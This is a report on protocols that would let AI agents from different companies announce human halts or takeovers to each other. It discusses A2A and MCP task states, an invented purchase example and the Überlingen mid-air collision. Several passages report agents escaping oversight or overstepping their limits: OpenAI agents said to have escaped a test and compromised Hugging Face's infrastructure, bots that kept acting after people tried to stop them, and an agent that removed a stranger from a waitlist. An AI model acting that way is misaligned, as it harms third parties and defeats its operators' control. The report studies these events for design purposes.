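# Protocols for AI agents from different developers to signal human overrides to each other

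## What is a human override, and which other agents would need to know of it?

A human override is an act by which an authorised person halts an AI agent or takes over its task. An AI agent is a system that plans and carries out tasks through software tools with little human supervision. It may search a catalogue, write to a supplier, run a program or pay a bill. Its operator is the person or organisation that runs it and answers for what it does. When someone at the operator presses a stop button, the agent should stop, but the button does not inform any agents from other companies that are negotiating with it, waiting for its reply or acting on something it promised. An override signal is a message telling them that an override has happened. No established standard for such messages appears to exist, and whether there should be one is an open question.

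The question arises because agents have begun to do business between companies. According to *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), Walmart has deployed negotiating agents from the firm Pactum for low-value contracts with thousands of suppliers, and Boeing, BP and other large buyers use similar procurement tools. In the paper's stylised supply negotiations, agents reached agreement 98.9% of the time but took almost three rounds on average, compared with a theoretical benchmark of 1.25. During each extra round, a person on one side might step in while the other side waits.

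*Agent-Native Applications* (2026) sketches a fuller arrangement in which a company's procurement agent negotiates with suppliers through a protocol such as A2A (Agent2Agent), an open standard for exchanging tasks between agents from different vendors. Preset limits determine which data the agent may see and how far it may commit the company without human approval. A supplier's sales agent would be a counterparty agent, meaning one that deals with the agent in question but is run by another operator.

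Agents also increasingly log in to servers and databases with the same kind of keys as staff. Munirathinam (2026) points out in *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* that a server cannot distinguish such an agent from the human whose key it holds. A counterparty would face the same difficulty after an override. If an employee takes over a negotiation and keeps using the agent's account, the messages may look much as they did before.

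### Four ways for a person to step in

People intervene in an agent's work in several ways, but only two count as overrides. *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance* (Feng, Kim and colleagues, 2025) examines 22 agentic systems and identifies two complementary controls: interruption, with which the user pauses or stops the agent, and takeover, with which the user assumes control of the task environment or of steps in the workflow. This report calls an interruption a halt and keeps the term takeover. A halted agent does nothing further until someone lets it resume, whereas after a takeover a person continues the task in the agent's place. A halt may be brief or permanent, and the person who orders it may not yet know how long it will last.

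Takeovers can be very short. *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues, 2026) recorded 20 people doing 20 web tasks each with an agent's help. On the standard tasks, the person performed on average 1.6 of the 8.7 steps, which took about 24 seconds out of 117. The paper also reports a "handback rate", the share of interventions after which the agent acted again. Some participants stepped in late and finished the job themselves, while others made a quick correction early and returned control. People intervened to correct errors and break the agent out of loops, but also to supply preferences they had never stated or to get past a captcha. An override is therefore weak evidence that an agent has malfunctioned. The tasks were everyday web errands, mostly looking things up, and people may behave differently when a supplier is waiting.

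Redirection, in which a person changes the instructions and the agent carries on, does not count as an override, because the agent keeps the task and can deal with the consequences itself. For example, a purchasing agent that now needs 80 units instead of 100 can send a new offer. Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026) built a test of redirection in *When Users Change Their Mind*, in which a user adds, corrects or withdraws a requirement while the agent is partway through a web task. They call these events interruptions, but the new message neither resets the agent nor discards its progress.

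A routine wait for approval is not a human override. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) grew out of a meeting of researchers, companies and government bodies, and its companion report on agents distinguishes the two. The report includes the power to pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent at any point under "interruptibility", and planned checkpoints at which the agent must ask before going on under "human oversight". Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) make similar distinctions for robots in *Harnessing Embodied Agents*, which presents a framework they tested only in simulation. Two of their five modes of human authority require approval before some or all actions, one lets a person pause or stop the robot at any time, one lets a person take direct control, and one provides only for review afterwards.

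One kind of intervention can easily become another. If an agent asks a manager to approve an order, the manager might refuse and shut the agent down, which is a halt, or might edit the order and send it personally, which is a takeover. An automatic stop, such as a tripped spending limit, is not a *human* override, although a counterparty waiting for an answer would get no reply, just as in a halt.

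### What an override leaves in progress

Stopping an agent does not stop everything the agent has started. Feng and colleagues found that the value of an interruption or takeover control depends partly on how the system treats actions that are under way or have just finished. The system might abort immediately, complete the current step, or try to roll back what it has done, and each choice leaves the outside world in a different state.

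*The Law of Stop* (2026) works through the places where someone could interrupt a running agent and what would escape at each:

- The company deploying the agent can cut its access to a tool, but the program may retry, use a substitute or find another route.
- The model's provider can stop the model answering. The program around the model keeps running, and the tool calls it has already issued stay issued.
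- Cutting the electricity stops the machine and may corrupt its logs, while effects elsewhere remain untouched.

For effects beyond the agent's own environment the paper's verdict is the same at every site: "Pending actions continue; completed changes remain."

The person who pressed stop may not know what those effects are. *Losing and Reclaiming Control* (2026), a study of publicly reported incidents with coding agents, describes an error message for a change that had succeeded, a recurring job that kept running past its cap, and a "Continue" button that repeated the same blocked step. It concludes that what a stop button leaves behind matters more than the button itself. It also argues that agents should separate completed actions from cancelled ones, and that people recovering from a stop need to establish what ran, what was saved and what reached an outside system. An operator that wanted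 to inform its counterparties would first need to know what had reached an outside system.

Incidents outside programming show that an agent's actions can keep affecting people after someone tries to stop or reverse them. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) classifies 695 documented failures between people and AI agents. In 42 of them, an attempted stop, override or handoff did not restore human control. In one, an Australian telecoms company's incident-management bot kept sending out field technicians by mistake while staff tried to stop it, and halting the bot did not recall the technicians already on the road. In another case, which the study classifies as failed repair, an agent testing a gym's booking system removed a stranger from a waiting list and could not put that person back. The collection covers only failures that became public, so its counts cannot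 show how common such events are. It also contains no case of agents acting for parties with conflicting interests, such as a buyer and a seller, so the incidents serve as analogies for those situations.

Some designs include a way to reverse what an agent has done. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) defines rollback as a return to an earlier checkpoint, with a compensating action for each operation that has since taken effect outside the system. If the agent placed an order, for instance, the system would cancel it. The definition requires that a compensating action be available. The Singapore companion report makes whoever controls the environment in which the agent runs responsible for reversing effects. But neither the agent's operator nor its cloud provider controls another company's warehouse or diary. If a supplier has set goods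 aside, they stay reserved until the supplier releases them or the reservation expires.

### An order stopped halfway

An invented purchase shows what an override can leave each party with. Three companies use agents from three different developers: a buyer has a purchasing agent, a supplier has a sales agent, and a haulier has a booking agent. The quantities come from the procurement example in *Collaboration Contracts for Cross-Organizational Industrial Agents* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026). The buyer wants 100 units for at most 1,000 in an illustrative currency, but would accept 80 or more. The supplier can offer 90 units at 10 each. The haulier can collect them within a certain time window.

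The purchasing agent has told the sales agent that these terms are acceptable and that formal confirmation will follow. It has also asked the booking agent to hold a lorry. An employee of the buyer then halts the purchasing agent. The employee may have spotted a wrong part number or just want an hour to think. The purchasing agent now does nothing further, so it does not withdraw its messages to the other two agents.

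| Agent | Working assumption | Promise so far | Possible next steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier's sales agent | The buyer wants 90 units at 10 each and is about to confirm | To set the units aside and keep the price open until the offer expires | Wait; send a reminder; begin packing early; sell the units to someone else once the offer expires |
| Haulier's booking agent | A load will be ready at the supplier's site within the window | To hold a lorry and driver for a limited time | Wait; ask for confirmation; turn away other work; release the lorry when the hold runs out |

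The two remaining agents may also communicate with each other, for example to agree a loading time, and each may reinforce the other's assumption that the order is going ahead. A second supplier, whose quote the purchasing agent declined that morning, has no unfinished business with the buyer and no evident need to know about the halt.

How much the companies owe one another depends on how far the order had got. In the model that Wang, Liu and colleagues propose, an "accept" in conversation creates no obligation by itself. Each company must confirm the same version of the same terms, and a status of "confirmation pending" does not count as consent. Under that rule, nobody in the example is bound yet. Had all three companies confirmed an hour earlier, the supplier would owe the goods, the haulier the carriage, and the buyer payment after accepting the delivery. Those commitments would survive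 the halt, because the model attaches them to the companies and keeps them in force when an agent restarts or a company replaces it. The model is a research design, not a rule of commercial law, but it draws a useful distinction. Halting the purchasing agent changes who handles the order for the buyer without changing what the buyer has agreed to.

### Reporting a stop and ordering one

An override signal informs its receiver that a person has overridden another agent. It does not order the receiver to do anything, unlike a stop command, which orders the receiver itself to stop. If the sales agent learned that a person at the buyer had halted the purchasing agent, it could still keep the units reserved, release them when its offer allowed, or ask its own operator what to do.

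Much of the available research concerns commands. In Munirathinam's Recuse Signal, for example, a server adds a line of text to the output that an agent is reading, and one version of the line means "halt". An agent that follows the specification must then issue no more commands, even if its task is unfinished. It should report what it has done and return control to its operator. Cancellation in A2A is also a command, since it asks another agent to abandon a task. *Airlock* (2026), which compares the stop controls of several agent systems, notes that the A2A protocol does not guarantee that cancellation will succeed.

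Evidence about how agents respond to orders to stop their own task applies only loosely to how they respond to reports that another agent has been told to stop, and vice versa. An agent that disregards such an order might readily take account of such a report, or it might overlook both. A supplier's agent has no general duty to obey a buyer's, so a command would raise the question of the sender's authority over the receiver. A report needs to be true and to come from someone in a position to know. An operator could combine the two by reporting the halt and asking the supplier not to ship, but the request would need whatever authority the contract gives the buyer.

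### Three possible answers

A halted agent cannot announce its own halt, so the message would have to come from the operator's staff or from the harness, the ordinary software that runs the model, passes it messages and executes its tool calls. The Singapore companion report advises developers to build override mechanisms outside the agent's reasoning, and the harness is one place to put them. If a person has taken over the agent's work, that person could also send the message.

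One possible answer is open broadcast, in which the operator's system sends an override signal to anyone able to receive it. In the example, the sales agent and the booking agent would both get it, and so might the losing supplier and agents that had never dealt with the buyer. Because the sender would not need a list of who was waiting, it could reach a party missing from its records, such as a subcontractor the haulier had brought in.

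With addressed notice, the signal goes only to counterparties that have unfinished business with the agent. The buyer's system would notify the sales agent and the booking agent of the halt, but not the losing supplier. To do this, it would need an up-to-date record of open offers, holds and promises that it could still read after the agent had stopped.

The remaining option is to send no signal. Counterparties would rely on timeouts and observed behaviour, as they might when a connection drops or a person forgets to reply. The sales agent would keep the units until its offer expired, and the booking agent would keep the lorry until its hold expired. Neither would need to know whether a person, a fault or a slow approval had caused the silence, and the buyer's employee could still phone.

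## What goes wrong when an override is not announced?

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Boeing 757 cargo plane and a Tupolev 154 airliner collided near Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people on board. Both aircraft carried working collision-avoidance units, which had coordinated their instructions so that the Tupolev would climb and the Boeing would descend. The Tupolev's crew instead obeyed a human controller and descended. The Boeing's unit kept advising descent, so both aircraft descended.

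The Boeing was in much the same position as an agent whose partner has dropped an agreed plan on a person's instructions. Nobody halted or took over an agent in the strict sense, because the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) only advises pilots, who do the flying.

### The last fifty seconds

TCAS interrogates the transponders of nearby aircraft, tracks their distance, bearing and altitude, and calculates the time until closest approach. It first alerts the crew with a traffic advisory. If the danger persists, it issues a resolution advisory, an instruction to climb or descend. When both aircraft have TCAS, the units coordinate to give opposite instructions.

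Germany's federal air accident bureau (BFU) reconstructed the events from flight recorders, radar and the memory of the Tupolev's TCAS computer. The times below come from its *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004).

| Time (UTC) | Controller in Zurich | Tupolev | Boeing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21:34:42 | Busy with a third aircraft | Traffic advisory | Traffic advisory; the copilot has left his seat |
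| 21:34:49 | Starts ordering the Tupolev to descend | The instructor in command tells the pilot to descend | Level at 36,000 feet |
| 21:34:56 | Finishes the order | Starts down as TCAS advises "climb" | TCAS advises "descend" and the captain complies |
| 21:35:03 | Repeats the order | Acknowledges it and keeps descending | Descending |
| 21:35:10 | Returning to the third aircraft | Descending | TCAS advises a faster descent |
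| 21:35:19 | Misses the Boeing's call | Descending | Reports a "TCAS descent" by radio |
| 21:35:24 | Occupied at a second workstation | TCAS advises a faster climb | Descending |
| 21:35:32 | | Collision at 34,890 feet | Collision at 34,890 feet |

In the Tupolev, a copilot with no official duties on the flight pointed out that TCAS was calling for a climb. The instructor replied that the controller was "guiding us down". The airline's manual gave them poor guidance, because it ranked lookout and air traffic control as the most important protection against collisions but also prohibited manoeuvres against a TCAS advisory. According to the BFU, the crew made their decision without taking into account that the other aircraft had very likely received the opposite advisory.

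The two TCAS units had coordinated their initial directions, and each could track the other aircraft's altitude, but neither received any message about what the other crew had decided. The units also did not coordinate their later, stronger advisories, which is why these came 14 seconds apart.

The Boeing's captain could have learned of the change over the radio, because both crews were on the same frequency. But his own advisory sounded during the last second of the controller's order to the Tupolev, and the BFU thinks he probably did not take in what the order meant for him. His copilot was not yet wearing a headset. Being able to hear the order was therefore not enough, because it was addressed to another crew and arrived just as the captain had to act.

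The controller did not know either. The Boeing's crew reported their descent 23 seconds after it began, when the frequency became free. Both pilots started speaking at once, which garbled the first part of the call, and a transmission at the controller's other workstation came in during the rest. TCAS equipment could report advisories to controllers automatically, but no one had yet activated that link.

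Controllers in Karlsruhe saw the conflict about two minutes before the collision. They tried eleven times to telephone Zurich, but technicians there had taken the direct lines out of service. They did not call on the international emergency frequency, and the BFU endorsed that decision. Such a call would have broken the rules and confused everyone involved, and the investigators could not establish whether either crew was listening. This is a reason not to improvise an open broadcast at the last minute, but a weaker reason to avoid broadcasts that receivers expect and know how to interpret.

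The missing announcement was one of many failures. The controller gave his order too late, he was working alone, and the international rules on TCAS were incomplete and partly contradictory. The BFU recommended that pilots follow a resolution advisory whatever a controller tells them, and that aviation authorities develop the automatic link to controllers. It did not recommend a message telling one aircraft that the other's crew was not following its advisory. Aviation could reduce the need for such a message by telling pilots not to override TCAS, but a similar rule for AI agents would defeat the purpose of having a human override.

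### Detecting a departure from the plan

Engineers also changed TCAS so that it could respond when a crew disobeyed it. They had known of the weakness before the accident. *SIR Final Report* (Chabert, 2004), written for the European air traffic organisation EUROCONTROL, dates its discovery to early 2000.

Version 7, which both aircraft carried, could already reverse its advisories if a manoeuvre was making matters worse, but only under strict conditions. It could not reverse within nine seconds of the first advisory or within four seconds of the calculated collision, which left a window of roughly 23 seconds at Überlingen. It also required the aircraft to be more than 100 feet apart vertically in the new direction, a condition that two aircraft descending side by side at similar rates might never meet. EUROCONTROL's *TCAS II version 7.1* (2014) lists this flaw as a contributory factor at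 Überlingen and in a Japanese accident in 2001.

Another obstacle was the rule for deciding which unit was in charge. In each pair, the aircraft with the lower transponder address was the "master", and only its unit could start a reversal. The other unit then changed direction to match. If the crew that disobeyed its unit was flying the other aircraft, that unit could detect the problem but could not start a reversal.

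Version 7.1 addressed both faults. Zeitlin, Arino and Kuchar explain in *Improving the Resolution Advisory Reversal Logic of the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System* that each unit now compares its own aircraft's vertical speed with the advisory it has issued. If the crew is not complying, the unit bases its calculations on the observed speed instead of assuming compliance. The change also relaxed the 100-foot condition. Chabert describes a further test, which predicts the vertical gap at closest approach and can trigger a reversal when the aircraft whose crew is not complying is not the master.

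EUROCONTROL reran the Überlingen encounter with an early form of this change, which doesn't require pilots to announce anything. According to the BFU, the simulation produced a reversal that would have separated the aircraft sufficiently if the Boeing's crew had followed it.

Chludzinski (2009), in *Evaluation of TCAS II Version 7.1 Using the FAA Fast-Time Encounter Generator*, compared two versions of TCAS II in about 8.4 million simulated encounters. A near-collision meant that aircraft passed less than 100 feet apart vertically.

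| Encounter | Near-collisions that version 7.1 prevented | Near-collisions that it added |
|---|---|---|
| Both aircraft have TCAS, one pilot ignores it | 648 | 40 |
| Only one aircraft has TCAS | 223 | 18 |
| Both aircraft have TCAS, both pilots comply | 0 | 23 |

The simulations deliberately used worst-case timing, so these counts do not measure how often such events happen in real airspace. Detection helped far more often than it harmed when someone departed from the plan, including when the other aircraft had no TCAS. False alarms also caused failures. In most of the 23 new failures with compliant pilots, an aircraft climbing or descending very fast needed time to change direction. Until it did, it appeared to be moving the same way as the other aircraft, so the software ordered an unnecessary reversal.

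Whether that drawback is acceptable depends on how often people depart from the plan. Zeitlin and colleagues found that the change reduced risk overall unless pilots followed about 99% of their advisories. In recordings from around Boston, most pilots failed to respond promptly and correctly, which suggests that they followed far fewer.

Detection also takes time. In simulations of encounters like Überlingen, Zeitlin and colleagues found that the change cut the probability of a near-collision by 46% overall but by only about 24% in the lowest altitude band. At low altitude, TCAS issues its advisories 15 to 20 seconds before closest approach, which leaves little time to detect that a pilot is not complying.

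TCAS 7.1 is the best argument for doing without a declared override signal, but it does not rely on inference alone. When the crew of the master aircraft disobeys, that aircraft's own unit detects this and radios the new direction to the other unit. This resembles an automatic announcement from the overridden side, except that it gives the revised plan without the reason.

The method also depends on conditions that business agents rarely share. TCAS tracks altitude continuously, and pilots are expected to begin a manoeuvre within five seconds. Precise instructions also help. Chludzinski found that replacing "adjust vertical speed" with the stronger "level off" often let the software detect a non-responding pilot sooner. A supplier's sales agent receives only occasional messages and may not know when to expect the next one.

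### When stopping one part leaves the rest running

In *The Law of Stop*, the law professor Oren Perez uses the railway as the model of a networked stop. Halting one train affects others, so railways must coordinate and sequence stops across the network. Agents are a harder case because models, tools, cloud services, users and downstream systems each carry out part of the activity, which may continue after any one of them stops. Perez focuses mainly on who has the power to stop what and on what evidence, but the work also surveys governance instruments and finds none that fully explains how to coordinate an interruption.

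Perez took about 1,400 cases from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms, to see how often harmful AI is stopped in practice. Two language models from different laboratories independently coded each case under a protocol fixed in advance. They recorded what stopped the system and who stopped it. If nothing stopped it, they judged whether anything could have.

Of the 1,213 incidents that Perez retained, roughly 80% involved no stop. Where a stop had been possible, what was missing depended on the system. For deepfakes, fraud and biased risk scores, someone usually had a practical means of intervening but no clear authority to use it. For physical harms and agentic systems, the means was mostly missing. Stops became more common as systems became more autonomous.

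The study's 80% figure is the share of incidents in which no stop occurred. The study did not count how often a stop occurred without dependent parties hearing of it, which could have happened only in the remaining fifth, or roughly 240 incidents. If anything, the figures suggest that being unable to stop harmful systems is the more common problem, and an override signal does not solve it.

A separate incident in *The Law of Stop* shows that the agents' own operator may be the uninformed party. In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from an internal test, and 700 of them compromised the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from, so it could not have addressed a notice to the agents' operator. OpenAI traced the intrusion to its own agents four days later.

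### A model withdrawn from everyone

Someone other than the operator or its counterparties can also start a halt. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5, the same model with some safeguards lifted, to a small group of cyber-defenders and infrastructure providers. Three days later, according to *The Law of Stop*, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees. The company had 90 minutes to comply, according to an Axios headline that Perez cites. It could not separate its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. Access returned in stages, and Fable 5 was available worldwide again on 1 July.

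Anthropic published a statement about the directive on the day it arrived, so people could find out why the models were unavailable. A program that depended on one of the models could detect that its requests were failing, but it could not tell from the failures alone whether the cause was a government order or a technical fault, or whether the interruption would last an hour or several weeks.

A counterparty would have seen even less. Suppose the buyer's purchasing agent in the earlier example had been running on Fable 5. The supplier's sales agent exchanges messages with the buyer's system, not directly with the model behind it. Its messages would have gone unanswered or, if the buyer's harness had switched to another model, the conversation would have continued as before.

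Nobody at the buyer would have pressed a stop button, so a signal reserved for overrides by the operator's own staff would not have covered this case. But, as after a halt, the supplier would have wanted to know whether anyone was still handling the order and when an answer might come.

### When silence is informative enough

The supplier can often act sensibly without an answer to either question, which is a serious objection to override signals. Once its offer expires, the supplier knows what to do with the units, whatever caused the silence, and it may learn sooner from an error code that the buyer's system is unavailable. One rule for every kind of silence is also easier to build and test than a separate rule for each cause.

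Suppliers would still need timeouts even if every developer adopted an override signal, because a crashed system may not send one and a company that has not adopted the standard will not. The benefit of a signal is therefore limited to what it adds to the timeout.

An unannounced override may do little harm in a short exchange, but it does more when agents are normally silent while they work. Suppose an agent needs two days to prepare a tender, and a person halts it after an hour. A timeout of less than two days would raise false alarms about agents that are working properly, while a two-day timeout would leave the partner waiting another 47 hours. Regular progress messages could shorten the wait, but only if the agent's actual work triggers them. Otherwise, the harness running the agent might keep reporting the task as open long after the agent has stopped.

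Timeouts also fail when the other side must do something irreversible before they expire. For example, the supplier might plan to cut the units to the buyer's dimensions at noon, with its offer open until five, and someone might halt the purchasing agent at eleven. The timeout would come five hours after the cut, whereas a notice at 11:05 would let the supplier postpone it. The supplier could refuse to cut anything before formal confirmation, and often it should, but that does not help if the halt follows the confirmation or if the delivery date forces the supplier to start early. The low-altitude TCAS results also show that observation is least useful when there is little time left to act on it.

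A human may take over from an agent without any break in the messages. The other aircraft's equipment was already tracking the Tupolev's altitude, so it could detect the descent. When an employee takes over a negotiation through the agent's account, the other agent has no comparable reading to check. Replies may become slower or less formal, but these signs are unreliable because agents can also be slow and people can paste in a standard answer.

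When an employee takes over from a company's agent without announcing it, it often does no harm, since the supplier is dealing with the same company either way. But the employee may not know what the two agents arranged. If the supplier's sales agent asks whether the collection window still stands, the employee may answer "yes" without having seen which window they had agreed on.

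## What can today's agent protocols say about a human stepping in?

An operator that wants to announce an override today has to use the protocols its agent already supports. The two main ones are A2A, which agents use to delegate work to each other, and the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which agents use to access tools and data sources. A2A can carry a sentence such as "a person has halted this agent", and MCP can sometimes carry a short reason for a cancellation. Neither has a standard message or status for a human override, so the receiving software has no fixed way to recognise one.

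### How two agents share a task in A2A

According to *A2A v1.0*, a guide for developers (Ghumare, 2026), version 1.0 of A2A froze on 12 March 2026. In each A2A exchange, the agent that asks for work is the client and the agent that does the work is the server. In the invented purchase, the buyer's purchasing agent would be a client of the supplier's sales agent and, in a separate exchange, of the haulier's booking agent.

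The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* sets out the following sequence:

1. The supplier publishes an agent card, a file that lists the sales agent's name, provider, skills and connection details.
2. The purchasing agent reads the card and sends a message, such as a request for 100 units.
3. The sales agent either replies at once or opens a task, which has its own identifier and a current state.
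4. The sales agent updates the state as it works. If it needs an answer from the buyer, for instance, it changes "working" to "input required".
5. The task ends as "completed", "failed", "canceled" or "rejected", and from then on it accepts no more messages.

A2A treats each agent as opaque. The buyer's side sees the sales agent's card, the task and its states, but not the agent's tools, memory or plans. If someone at the supplier halts the sales agent, the buyer's side can learn this only from the task's state or a message.

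In A2A, a task's state describes the server's work, but no equivalent state describes the client's. A human override at the supplier therefore raises different problems from one at the buyer.

### When the supplier's agent is halted

Suppose a supplier employee steps in while the sales agent is preparing a quote. A2A defines nine states, and the table compares each with a halt and a takeover.

| A2A state | Meaning | After a halt | After a takeover |
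|---|---|---|---|
| Unspecified | The state is unknown | Uninformative | Uninformative |
| Submitted | The server has acknowledged the task | Accurate only if work had not begun; looks like a queue | Accurate only until the person begins |
| Working | The agent is actively processing the task | False | Hides the fact that a person is doing the work |
| Input required | The agent needs more input from the user | Keeps the task open, but requests something the buyer cannot supply | Fits only if the person has a question for the buyer |
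| Auth required | The agent needs authorisation to proceed | Keeps the task open, but suggests that the buyer should obtain permission | Does not fit |
| Completed | The task finished successfully | False | Accurate once the person finishes, without showing who did the work |
| Failed | The task finished with an error | Suggests a fault and closes the task | False while the person is working |
| Canceled | The task ended early through cancellation | Fits a permanent halt, without showing who cancelled or why | False while the person is working |
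| Rejected | The agent has decided not to do the task | Attributes a person's decision to the agent | False while the person is working |

A temporary halt fits the task states worst. The four final states close a task for good. If the supplier marks the task "canceled" and the employee releases the agent an hour later, the two agents must open a new task. They can place it in the same conversation and refer to the old one by its identifier, but by then the buyer may have gone to another supplier.

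"Auth required" is probably the best substitute. A2A provides it for cases such as an agent needing a person's approval before a destructive action. The server must normally attach an explanation, and it can resume as soon as approval arrives, without waiting for another message from the client. The supplier could set this state and add a note that its own staff are reviewing the quote.

The drawback is that the state normally passes responsibility to the client. A buyer's agent that receives it is expected to reply, supply the authorisation or find someone who can. If that agent is working for another agent, it can pass the request up the chain. After a halt at the supplier, only the supplier's staff can give permission, so software that reacts to the state without reading the note could ask the buyer's employees for an approval they have no power to give.

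AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026), a post from a project that builds identity tools for agents, points out that A2A also does not specify what an approval covers, how long it lasts or how someone revokes it. A manager who withdraws an approval has no standard A2A message for that either.

If the supplier's software does not change the task's state, the task may keep showing "working" after the agent has stopped. By default, a client that sends a message waits until the task reaches a final state or an interrupted one ("input required" or "auth required"). Ghumare warns that this default already causes timeouts on long jobs. After an unreported halt, the buyer's request could hang until another part of the system ended it.

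Some developers have begun to infer more from A2A's task states than the protocol defines. The documentation for AG2, a framework for building agents, advises programmers to treat a cancelled task "as an operator or server decision rather than a fault". That is sensible for an AG2 program, but another company's software may set "canceled" because the client asked for cancellation, so the state alone does not establish that a person intervened.

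A2A's message labels also don't show whether a person or software wrote a message. Each message has the role "user" if it goes from client to server and "agent" if it goes from server to client. If an employee of the supplier took over and typed the replies, they would still be labeled "agent". Messages from an employee of the buyer would be labeled "user", just as the purchasing agent's were.

### When the buyer's agent is halted

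In the original example, someone halts the purchasing agent, which is the client. A2A has no state that describes a halted client. The task on the supplier's server may well be at "input required", because the sales agent is waiting for the buyer's confirmation, and the task can keep that status while nobody at the buyer is working on an answer.

The buyer's harness could ask the supplier to cancel the task, but the request may fail. Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1*, a reference for Google's implementation, lists three fields in a cancellation request: a routing label, the task's identifier and free-form metadata. No field is reserved for why the task is being cancelled or who decided to cancel it.

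A developer can put both in the metadata. AG2's documentation shows something close to an override signal in existing software. In its example, a program cancels a task and gives the reason as "operator override", which the documentation recommends for later audits of who cancelled what and why. But A2A defines no vocabulary for such reasons, so another supplier's system might store the phrase without acting on it. The phrase also accompanies a command to stop, so if the buyer's employee only wants an hour to think, the supplier could release the 90 units that the employee may still want.

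A plain message is better suited to a pause. While the task is open, the buyer's harness can send "A person has paused our agent; please keep the offer open if you can." This needs no change to A2A, and a sales agent built on a language model could probably understand it. The supplier's ordinary software, such as a packing scheduler, could not rely on free text in the same way. The A2A specification also warns against relying on messages to deliver critical information, since a client that loses its connection may miss some status messages and a server need not keep every message in the task's history.

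If the buyer sends nothing, the supplier may even receive signs that all is well. The supplier can send updates to a web address that the buyer has registered, and the buyer's system must acknowledge each one with a success code. It can keep doing so while the purchasing agent is halted. The code confirms only that the buyer's system received the update, but the supplier could easily take it as evidence that an agent is dealing with it.

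### Who can follow a task

A2A gives clients three ways to follow a task:

- With polling, the client repeatedly requests the current state. This works even where a firewall blocks incoming connections, but the client learns of a change only at its next request.
- With streaming, the server sends each change over an open connection. A client that loses the connection can reconnect and get the current state, though it may have missed messages in between.
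- With a webhook, the server posts each change to an address that the client has registered. It must try at least once, and it may give up on an address after repeated failures.

All three concern one task at a time, and none is restricted to the client that opened the task. The specification allows a server to stream the same task to several clients, for example when a team is monitoring a long job, but each client needs access, which the server controls. AGNTCY notes that A2A requires an authorisation check on every operation but leaves who may see what to each agent's own rules.

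In the purchase, the haulier's booking agent has its own task with the buyer and normally no access to the buyer's task with the supplier. If it asked about that task, the supplier's server should reply "not found", as it would for a task that does not exist. This protects confidentiality, but an update to one task does not reach everyone the override affects. The buyer's harness would have to notify the supplier and the haulier separately. A2A therefore fits addressed notice much better than open broadcast.

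Anyone can usually read an agent card, but it is poorly suited to broadcasting a halt because it has no field for the agent's current condition. Operators are expected to change the card rarely, and the specification recommends that clients keep a stored copy, so some readers could see a halt notice late. Only servers have to publish a card, so the purchasing agent might not have one.

### Adding an override to A2A

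Developers can add functions to A2A through extensions. A web address identifies each extension, and an agent lists that address on its card. To use an extension, a client names it in a request, and the extra data travels in the metadata of messages or tasks. Google's *A2A Extensions* describes one already in use, which adds a structured log of the steps an agent takes.

An override extension could work the same way. The supplier's software could leave a task at "auth required" and add machine-readable data showing that the supplier's staff had halted the agent. The buyer's harness could attach similar data to a message about a halt on the buyer's side. Messages and metadata already pass in both directions, so developers would mainly need to agree on a vocabulary.

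Getting companies to agree on an extension is the hard part, because an agent that does not support it will normally ignore it. The server can mark an extension as required, but it must then refuse clients that do not support it. That would be excessive for a courtesy notice, since a supplier would be turning away customers whose agents could not report overrides. An optional extension would avoid this but reach only the companies that had adopted it.

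A new task state would be more visible. Proposal 1858 to the A2A project would add two states, "paused by client" and "paused by agent", and a command to pause a task. *session/suspend + session/await_resumption*, by the developer kennethsinder, cites that proposal and suggests a similar change to the Agent Client Protocol, which connects coding agents to programming tools. Under this second proposal, a pause could take effect immediately, after the current step, or after the current work is finished, and the agent could later resume with its earlier conversation intact. Version 1.0 of A2A still had only the nine states in the table when Ghumare described it in late August 2026.

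kennethsinder argues that a single "paused" label would hide a difference that matters to the people supervising an agent: whether an operator paused it or it paused itself to wait for something. The two labels work well in a programming tool, where the client is the program through which a person controls the agent. They work less well between companies. In A2A the client is often another company's agent, so "paused by client" would mean that the buyer had requested the pause. If the supplier's employee halted the supplier's own agent, the nearest label would be "paused by agent", which would also cover an agent that had stopped by itself. A state for human overrides would need to show that the agent's own operator had stepped in.

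### Cancellation and user input in MCP

MCP connects an agent to tools. Its client is software on the agent's side, and its server provides a tool, such as access to a supplier's stock database. The current specification dates from 28 July 2026. Model Context Protocol's *Cancellation* (2026) describes how a client withdraws a request that is still running.

How a client cancels a request depends on how it connects to the tool. When the tool runs as a local program, the client sends a cancellation message with the request's identifier and an optional reason, for which the specification gives the example "User requested cancellation". Over the web, the client closes the connection it was using to wait for the response, and the server must treat any disconnection as a cancellation. Clients are also expected to close the connection when a request takes too long.

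The reason field is missing on the web connections that companies use to reach each other's tools, although it is available on connections where both programs typically belong to the same operator. A supplier's server therefore cannot distinguish an employee's decision to stop from a timeout or a network failure.

Servers are even more restricted and may send a cancellation message only to end a subscription that the client has opened. If a supplier's employee stops a stock check, the server cannot use this message to inform the buyer's agent. It might return an error, but the cancellation rules provide no standard way to indicate that a person stopped the check.

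The July revision also removed sessions from the protocol. According to Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), a server that needs to connect one request with the next now issues its own reference, which the client includes in later requests. This makes large services easier to run, but it leaves MCP with no session that anyone could mark as halted or under human control. If someone halts the purchasing agent between two stock checks, there is no open request to cancel, and the server just receives no further requests. An optional extension supports long-running jobs, but a halted agent may not have one open.

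MCP can bring a person into an exchange through elicitation, a feature introduced in Model Context Protocol (2025) that lets servers request additional information from users. A supplier's ordering tool might use it to request the buyer's preferred delivery address. But the server initiates this request, whereas a person initiates an override. An employee may supply an address without halting the agent, or halt the agent without ever receiving a request.

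### Drafts at the IETF

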